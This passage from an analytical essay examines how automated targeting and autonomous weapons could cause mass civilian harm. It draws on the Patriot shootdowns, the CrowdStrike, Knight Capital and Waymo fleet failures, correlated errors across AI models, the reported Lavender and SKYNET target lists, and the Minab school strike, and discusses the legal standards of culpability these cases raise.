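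Ding's own explanation starts earlier, with the way armed forces buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Ding thinks this leads to accidents by producing confusing displays, hiding dangers that only users would notice, and leaving known faults in place. Hawley told him that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

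His clearest example is a Patriot that failed to fire. In 1991 a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time, and nobody had expected crews to go so long without restarting it. Engineers knew of the error and had already written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent. They might have learned how long the computers stayed on if they had been in closer contact with crews.

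Procurement explains why the missile criteria were so broad that the Tornado fit them, but it doesn't explain the dead transponder or the communications equipment still in transit. Ding's evidence that the waterfall method makes accidents more likely is also limited. Most American military software was developed with that method, so systems that never had an accident probably were too. His one contrasting case is the flight-planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers repaired it within 12 hours with help from its users. He accepts that this was a single mission. A mistake in a flight schedule is also less dangerous than one in a missile battery.

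Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly concludes that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once an army fields a system. The 2006 test partly supports this, since new software and a new command team did not solve the problem. If the group is right, *d* depends heavily on engineers and buyers who may have left the programme before the operator is recruited.

### What ended each failure

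None of the people who approved these shots recognised the mistake in time.

| Accident | What ended it | What would probably have happened with nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The missile destroyed the aircraft | The same shot, if the battery was set to fire automatically |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The missiles destroyed the aircraft | The same shot, if the battery was set to fire automatically |
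| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The missiles destroyed the aircraft | Perhaps no shot, since Aegis had the altitude right |
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Accounts differ on how long it fired | It would have fired until it jammed or ran out of shells |

In the three shootdowns, the failure stopped because there was nothing left to shoot at, so they are a poor test of Scharre's main claim that a person would stop a weapon that kept choosing wrong targets. The Gettysburg case is a better test because the crew fired at two friendly jets and then held fire on a third, although this does not prove that they had realised their mistake.

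Accident inquiries also leave out the errors that people catch, because a launch that somebody prevents kills no one and rarely leads to a public investigation. The Register (2004) repeats an anecdote from the Iraq war in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Pilots also complained that Patriot radars kept locking on to them, and nearly all of these pilots returned safely. Their transponders or the Patriot crews may have protected them.

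If the crews in Iraq rejected no false alarms, batteries firing by themselves would have shot down the same two aircraft. If the crews rejected nine out of ten, the batteries would have shot down about 20 over the same 30 days, provided that commanders left them switched on. Commanders would surely have intervened before then, but first somebody would have had to notice that an aircraft was missing, work out what had shot it down, and get an order to the battery. In the Tornado's case, that order would have had to go through the neighbouring battery's radio.

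## Whether identical systems fail together

The two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq came ten days apart, and each involved only part of the force. Nobody has publicly reported an autonomous weapon failing across a whole fleet. Such failures may be rare, or armies may not yet have used fleets large enough to see one. But civilian companies run identical software on thousands or millions of machines, and some of those machines have failed together.

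### A fault that waited five months

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file crashed "millions" of them, according to The Hacker News (2024).

Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out to catch new kinds of attack. The fault dated from February, when the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testers missed this. Their patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never had to read a 21st value. The first patterns sent to customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble, but the July file included a pattern without it. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and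 because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. An automatic check had passed the file because it assumed that there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but this did not help computers that had already crashed. Because Falcon loads early when a computer starts, many crashed again at every restart until a technician deleted the file by hand. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

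CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, beginning with its own machines, as an earlier review described (CrowdStrike, 2024), but it did not do this with the pattern files. It now sends those files to a small test group first, then to progressively larger groups of customers, and pauses between stages to look for crashes. If the July file had first gone to 1% of the computers, it would probably have crashed only those, because the failure was immediate and obvious.

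Releasing software in stages helps less when a fault appears only under rare conditions. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs had been on customers' computers since February, and no staged release would have exposed it while every pattern had a wildcard for the 21st input. An army could likewise release a classifier in stages all summer and discover only at the first snowfall that it fails in snow, when every drone already has it.

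The computers in the CrowdStrike accident stopped working, as the F-22s' computers did at the International Date Line. So the accident is good evidence that copies of the same software can fail within minutes of each other, but not that they would attack the wrong people together.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, is a closer match for a runaway gun because its software kept running. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the American markets regulator, reconstructs what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

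The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers. In the days before the accident, a technician installing new code missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On seven servers the switch started the new code, and on the eighth it started Power Peg. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they hadn't retested Power Peg afterward, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

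Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

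No automatic control stopped the orders, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the program was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This left Power Peg on all eight, and the seven began to fail in the same way.

The accident began because one server differed from the other seven, and the attempted repair made it worse by giving all eight the same fault. Eight correct copies would have been safer than the mixture. An army that runs several versions of its targeting software could have the same problem, particularly if it has to replace one quickly.

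Knight's program had no equivalent of running out of ammunition. The drone with four missiles, finding a target every ten minutes, would have fired its last missile 40 minutes into those 45 minutes.

### Thousands of cars with one fault

Robotaxis are more like autonomous weapons than office computers are, because they use classifiers to drive themselves among people. Waymo has repeatedly recalled thousands of its robotaxis at a time, usually by sending them a software update wirelessly.

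*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), both filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describe the first two recalls in the table. The details of the later recalls come from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, except for the numbers, which come from a less reliable source, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

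| Recall | Cars | What the software could do | Incidents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on past a stopped school bus | 12 traffic citations, no collisions |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway roadworks at speed | 13 cars entered roadworks |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drive in a closed freeway lane | 11, no collisions |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off after losing sight of a police officer's signal | One collision |

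Another recall, in May 2026, covered nearly 3,800 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

For the first two recalls in the table, Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect. On 18 May 2026, the worst day in the roadworks filing, only seven cars, or 0.2% of those recalled, drove between the cones into closed lanes. The others had the same fault but did not meet the conditions that set it off, because the roadworks were in particular places. A shared fault causes a mass failure only if the trigger is shared too, as it was when CrowdStrike sent it to everyone.

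All seven cars were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and five others had made a similar mistake in Phoenix on a single day in April. Machines in the same place tend to encounter the same conditions that trigger errors. An army would probably send a whole swarm to one city, where every drone would face the same snow or low sun. The swarm's failures could therefore resemble the CrowdStrike outage more than the failures of a taxi fleet spread over several states.

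Repairs took time and did not always work. Waymo dated the first school-bus incident to 22 September 2025 and began sending out a fix 44 days later. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district recorded another violation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it knew of came after it. By 29 June Waymo had updated every car affected by the roadworks fault, but further incidents led California to ban its cars from freeways in November. The company then suspended freeway service across the country.

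### Fleets that stopped in traffic

In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that Saturday. But requests rose so sharply that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Some robotaxis blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

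Suppose 500 cars each ask one question every ten minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Twenty-five people can keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask once a minute, the company needs 250. The cars could all get stuck without a shared software fault, because they relied on the same small group of people. Drones that wait for approval would have the same weakness in a battle that produced hundreds of doubtful targets at once. If an unanswered request means no attack, the delay does no harm to civilians, but tired controllers might start approving targets without looking. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". A commander with a long queue of requests would be tempted to make a similar change so that drones asked for approval less often.

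A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A column on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) mentions several rear-end collisions. The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear, because the Los Angeles Times puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet in the hundreds, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000.

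The iFeng column attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered an emergency rule that made the cars stop where they were. That would explain why so many stopped together, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, when FintecDaily (2026) reported that the service had reopened in parts of the city.

### Safer on average

Even with these shared faults, Waymo's cars have a much better injury record than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles to March 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's safety page, which covers about 271 million miles to June, shows 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three for the robotaxis and about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

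These are the company's own figures, although Quartz notes that the research has been peer reviewed. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. An earlier edition of Waymo's page compared the figures with human crash rates on surface streets. That comparison may not be a good guide to freeways, where the cars drove into roadworks.

If a single faulty update made 55 robotaxis crash seriously on the same morning, just 1.4% of the 3,871 in the July recall, the robotaxis would have been no safer than human drivers over all 271 million miles.

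The mileage is also a poor guide to how likely such a release is. Hundreds of millions of miles are enough to estimate the rate of separate crashes, but for a fault that arrives with an update, each update counts as only one trial. If Waymo had made 50 major updates without a mass crash, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of one is below about 6% per update. The problem is harder for an army, which may have launched a full swarm only a few times, or never.

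### Whether different suppliers would help

Buying from several suppliers protects against some shared faults. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected by the CrowdStrike failure because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. If an army divided its drones equally between two programs that share no code, a similar error in one program would affect only half of them.

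Mistakes in recognition are harder to keep independent, because programs from different suppliers may learn to make the same ones. The best evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, answered by 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

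Having the same developer raised agreement between models by only about two to seven percentage points, other things being equal. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and an answer key can be wrong. But an army would prefer the most accurate classifiers, and would want to know whether they tended to fail on the same people.

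Taking a vote among models does not always help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several of them shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models that forecast events. By the same arithmetic as for fleets of weapons, averaging three such models is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (the paper gives 1.3), and averaging an unlimited number would be worth 1.3.

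Programming tests are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. This may be because suppliers train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave, because counting suppliers may overstate the models' diversity. It also warns that similar AI agents can react to the same information in the same way at the same time and spread shared errors through a network.

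None of these experiments tested weapons, and a program that answers questions about law is very different from one that looks for rifles. The same causes could still lead different targeting systems to make similar errors, particularly if suppliers train them on the same few collections of military images. The radar tests by Liu and colleagues are inconclusive because the results do not show whether the ten methods gave the same wrong answers.

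The measure that Kim and colleagues used also needs adapting. If the only answers are "target" and "not a target", two classifiers that are both wrong about someone always agree, so an army would need to know how often both are wrong about the same person. Suppose two classifiers each mark 2% of civilians as fighters, and a drone attacks only people whom both mark. Among 100,000 civilians, one classifier alone would mark 2,000. If the two made independent errors, both would mark about 40 of the same people. If the second repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would mark 1,000. That is half as many as with one classifier, but a commander who assumed independence would expect 40 deaths and could cause 1,000.

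### Lost links, enemies and deaths

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven of its cars entered the roadworks. It owns the cars and can normally reach them by radio. An army can't rely on doing the same, because its enemy will try to jam the link, and a drone over hostile ground may have no safe place to stop. The drone's designers have to decide in advance what it does when it loses contact. If it lands or crashes, civilians are safer, but the enemy can defeat the whole fleet with a jammer. If it carries on, nobody can call it back when something goes wrong. The iFeng column reports that a draft Chinese standard requires self-driving cars to cope by themselves when communications fail. A car can do this by pulling over, but an army might want its drones to keep attacking.

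Roadworks confuse robotaxis by accident, but in a war the enemy will look for whatever confuses the drones and put it in front of them. This does not require breaking into the software, since a pattern painted on a roof might make every drone misread what is below. Usually the enemy would want the drones to miss or ignore its troops, which would not harm civilians. But it might also want to draw the drones away from its soldiers and towards something else, with little concern for who was there. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that tricks that fool one model can also fool others, so a second supplier may offer less protection against an enemy than against accidental errors.

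CrowdStrike's customers got nearly all their computers back within ten days, and Waymo could park its cars while engineers looked for a fault. Staged releases depend on this kind of recovery because they let a few machines fail to protect the rest. An army could send 100 drones ahead of the other 9,900, but if those 100 had the snow fault from the earlier swarm example, they would kill about 81 civilians before the army could discover it.

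## Target lists in Gaza and Iran, and where error becomes policy

The Israeli and American armed forces have used software to help draw up lists of thousands of targets. People approved the targets, and ordinary bombs and missiles then hit them. Nobody has publicly reported an army sending 10,000 drones into a city to choose their own victims, but errors in a target list could kill thousands of people without any weapon choosing its own targets. Whether those deaths would be accidents depends on what the people using the list knew about its errors.

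### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a program of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom it could kill. Yuval Abraham's main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

By these accounts, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data about them. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of those characteristics they shared. Fortune adds that the training data included some civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to treat rescuers as militants.

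A book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, suggests useful signs, such as changing phones or addresses often. It isn't clear that Lavender used them. If it did, Israel's own bombing and evacuation orders would have caused a distribution shift that made these signs misleading, because most people in Gaza had fled their homes and many had lost or shared phones.

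The list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. One officer told Abraham that its length depended on the army's threshold for calling someone a Hamas operative, and that lowering it added police and civil defence workers. This is the same choice as in the example of the drone above the road, but applied to a whole population.

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war. About 90% had a link to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. If 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong, the program had wrongly marked 3,700 people.

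The 10% error rate must be a share of the people on Lavender's list. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of Gaza's 2.2 million people, it would have made 220,000 mistakes, about six times the number of names on the list. The reported figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.17%.

More than 3,700 people could have been wrongly marked. The check reportedly looked for a link to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so it may have counted members with desk jobs as correctly marked even though they may be civilians under the laws of war. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so 3,700 can't be read as a death toll.

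According to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. A woman on the list was probably a mistake, but this check could not detect a male civilian. At that rate, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred officers could spend half an hour on each name and finish in about 23 eight-hour days. The length of the list alone therefore doesn't explain such short checks, although slower ones would have given real militants more time to fight or hide.

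The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts, that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military also insists that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The officers' accounts don't contradict the claim that people decide, because somebody who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision, but the officers and the military disagree about how much thought went into it.

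### Bystanders and the wrong man

Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army let officers kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a few attacks on senior commanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's attacks. This supports the sources' account of the limits on civilian deaths, but not what they said about Lavender's accuracy.

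The limits were maximums. If the army had killed all 37,000 people on the list and 15 bystanders with each, about 590,000 people would have died, more than a quarter of Gaza's population. When the article appeared, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths from the whole war.

Misidentification and the rule about bystanders should be considered separately. Suppose, for illustration, an army attacks 5,000 people from a list in which 10% of the entries are wrong, and each attack kills its target and three bystanders.

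| Who dies | Number |
|---|---|
| Militants | 4,500 |
| Civilians wrongly marked as militants | 500 |
| Bystanders near wrongly marked civilians | 1,500 |
| Bystanders near militants | 13,500 |

Of the 15,500 civilians, 2,000 die because the list was wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong names and *b* the average number of bystanders killed per attack, the share of civilian deaths that a perfect list would have prevented is

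*e*(1 + *b*) / (*e* + *b*),

or about 13% in this example. A stricter rule that cut the average from three bystanders to one would save 10,000 people even if the list did not improve. With a 10% error rate, wrong names account for most of the civilian deaths only if attacks kill fewer than one bystander for every eight targets.

Attacks on family homes would usually exceed that. The officers told Abraham that the army often waited until a man was at home, where he was easier to find, and sometimes bombed the house after he had left. When that happened, the army was wrong about where the man was, but the family died because the rule allowed officers to kill them to reach him. If the officers' accounts are right, the rule about bystanders probably killed more civilians than Lavender's misidentifications did.

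### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The base rate matters even more when the targets are very rare. *Skynet Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Analysts looked for phones in Pakistan that moved and made calls as the couriers' phones did. They examined about 55 million phone identities, which the slides call selectors.

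The analysts had only seven known couriers. They trained a program on six of them and a random sample of other phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. Then they tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. When they set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18% of the other phones. Adding phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" cut this to 0.008%.

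If the program wrongly marked 0.18% of 55 million phones, it would mark about 99,000 innocent people. At 0.008%, it would mark 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, an invented number, the program would find 500 of them. Innocent people would then make up 99.5% of everyone marked at the higher error rate and 90% at the lower one. The higher rate is almost the same as the one calculated from Lavender's reported figures, but only about 10% of Lavender's list would have been wrong, because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants in a much smaller population.

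Seven couriers are too few to test such a program well. If it found four of them, the share it would find among all couriers could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's assessment "ridiculously optimistic". In Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, his objection depended on whether the agency had tested the program on the same records it used for training. The slides show that the analysts kept each courier out of the training data before testing the program on him, which partly answers the objection. But it's unclear whether they did the same for the innocent phones, which determine the false positive rate.

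Privacy International's title, *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, is a much stronger claim than the slides support. The findings in the slides are marked preliminary, and the slides don't record any attack. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that nobody outside the government knows what the NSA did with the results. It cites a total of 3,994 people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004, so the United States cannot have attacked everyone in a group of 99,000.

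It is also unclear whether the agency would have passed along every phone above the threshold. The analysts also ranked the phones and found that 21 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, which they took as a hopeful sign. But if they acted only on the top 500, hundreds of innocent people would be at risk.

According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the program picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who interviews militants may travel much as their couriers do. Zaidan later sued the American government, claiming that he was on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he could only speculate about a connection between SKYNET and such a list. SKYNET shows how many innocent people an apparently accurate program can mark,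 but there is no evidence that it selected anyone for attack or that its errors killed anyone.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Intercept (2026) reports at least 175 deaths.

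The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off from the base, opened new entrances and painted a sports field. Commercial satellite images showed these changes. But the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which ran the attack, reportedly used the agency's data without checking that it was up to date.

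In March a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to a "targeting error". The full report was nearly complete by autumn, but Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In late November the Russian site 72news, relaying an article in The Atlantic, said there was still no official explanation. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

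Those officials told the Los Angeles Times about several missed chances to catch the mistake. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school, although it's uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

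Officers put the site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, along with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some officers expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials didn't know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence, according to a person familiar with the matter.

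Other sources blame people who ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the officers relied on a different program from the one with the warnings, or never saw them.

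Some allege that AI played a role in the strike, but this is unproven. No public evidence shows that a program misidentified the school, and the school's military label was years old. The best-supported explanation is that nobody corrected that label before people approved the attack. Software may have contributed by speeding up the process and making officers too confident in its results.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran judged those responsible more harshly in September. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. The mission said the Americans had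 relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there, which is hard to reconcile with an old label being the only cause. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

The strike fell far short of mass harm, but the same weakness could affect thousands of targets. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war. If 1% of them had labels as outdated as the school's, and attacks on those sites killed an average of ten civilians each, 1,300 civilians would have died. The labels would have gone out of date separately, with no common software fault, but the same lack of checks would have let them all through.

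### Whether a known error is still an accident

Accidents seem different from policy partly because nobody can predict when they will happen. A large target list removes much of that uncertainty. If each of 37,000 names independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 3,700, with a standard deviation of about 58. A commander could think that any one man on the list was probably a militant and still be almost certain that more than 3,500 of the others were not, without knowing which ones.

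Such deaths are arguably tolerated errors. If a commander lowers the threshold because he is running out of targets, the additional deaths result from his decision, so he can't describe them as bad luck.

The main reply is that all military force puts civilians at risk. Artillery crews know that some shells will land off target, and an army that had to be certain about every target could hardly fight. People who build a motorway can predict that drivers will die on it, but nobody calls those deaths murder. Human analysts also make mistakes, usually at a rate nobody has measured. If measuring the error rate made a commander more culpable, armies would have a reason to stop measuring it.

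The reply is right that foreseeing a death is not the same as wanting it, but that distinction doesn't excuse errors a commander could easily have prevented. The motorway comparison is also imperfect because the builders don't pick out particular drivers to kill, while a target list names people for the army to attack.

Wrongful deaths fit the idea of a policy much better when a feasible check would have prevented them, so it is more useful to count those deaths separately. Suppose a half-hour review of each name would catch 60% of the 3,700 errors. If the army skips the review and attacks everyone on the list, it kills 2,220 misidentified people because it skipped the review and another 1,480 because its intelligence is limited. The check would have taken even less time at Minab, where a recent satellite picture showed a playground.

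Time is sometimes a constraint. Suppose 300 of 1,000 planned targets carry warnings about old intelligence, and each takes an analyst two hours to check. Fifty analysts would need 12 hours, which may be too long if enemy missiles are already in the air. But the United States chose when to start its war with Iran, and a fenced-off building was a fixed target. The argument from military necessity is stronger when the target is a militant who may disappear by morning, although bombing his house rather than waiting is also a choice.

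### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Whether an attack broke the rules of war is a separate legal question from whether anyone committed a crime. According to Just Security, an attack aimed at a school with no military use breaks the rule of distinction, whatever the attacker believed. The United States makes an exception if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and failing to do so is a separate violation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to verify.

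Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify covers the whole targeting process, including any stage that uses decision-support software. An officer therefore can't meet that duty just by assuming that a program has checked.

Personal guilt depends much more on what the attacker knew. The table applies the usual distinctions to the man with the pipe.

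| What the commander knew | Legal term | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The man was a civilian | Intent | War crime |
| There was a serious risk that he was a civilian, but the commander attacked without checking | Recklessness | War crime under some readings of the law |
| Nothing of the risk, though ordinary care would have revealed it | Negligence | Usually no war crime, but perhaps a breach of military duty |
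| Nothing of the mistake, despite all feasible checks | Honest mistake | Usually no crime |

Courts and lawyers disagree mainly about recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians or civilian buildings intentionally. Just Security argues that even gross negligence would not be enough, and that the facts known in March 2026 fell well short of intent. Lawfare argues that individuals who acted recklessly enough at Minab may be guilty of a war crime, and the UN mission based its finding on recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a precedent for this view in 2003, when it ruled in the case of General Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

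Tolerated error doesn't fit easily into these categories. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or knows that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this as requiring near certainty. A commander using the 37,000-name list can be nearly certain that attacking everyone on it would kill some misidentified civilians, but in any single attack the chance that the target is misidentified is 10%. A prosecutor might argue for intent by treating the campaign as one act, while the defence would insist on judging each strike separately. Under the earlier assumption, at least 90% of the people SKYNET marked would be innocent, so if a commander ordered attacks on all of them, even the separate strikes would be much harder to defend.

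Bystander deaths raise a different legal question, which is whether the attack was proportionate. A commander who allows up to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant knows that he may be killing civilians, so misidentification is no defence. The law doesn't specify how many deaths are too many, and the Rome Statute makes such an attack a crime only if the commander knew that the harm would be "clearly excessive". A fixed limit makes it easier to prove what he was willing to accept, but it also lets his officers say that they followed a rule.

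For Minab, Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law the more realistic charge. It covers negligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But it applies only to service members, and the prosecutor would have to connect the failure to a particular one. That may be hard, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to an official who spoke to KEYT. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not choose the target, and the officers who approved it seven years later may never have seen his notes.

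## Whether cheap drones could kill a large population

Ordinary bombs and missiles caused the deaths in Gaza and at Minab. Both main positions in the dispute concern a possible future weapon, a drone so cheap and autonomous that an army could send thousands at once to hunt people down. If nobody can build such drones in large numbers, or if most of them never reach anyone, they could not cause mass harm, whether through a software fault or on orders.

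### Libya, March 2020

The best-known candidate for the first killing by an autonomous drone comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 forces allied with the UN-backed government in Tripoli attacked the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter about the size of a dinner plate that can carry over a kilogram of explosive. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

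Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so remotely piloted aircraft may have made all of them. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that any Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets at the time. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" seems to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems mentioned at the end of the previous sentence, though an article in The Verge took it to mean Haftar's soldiers. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also firing in the same battle.

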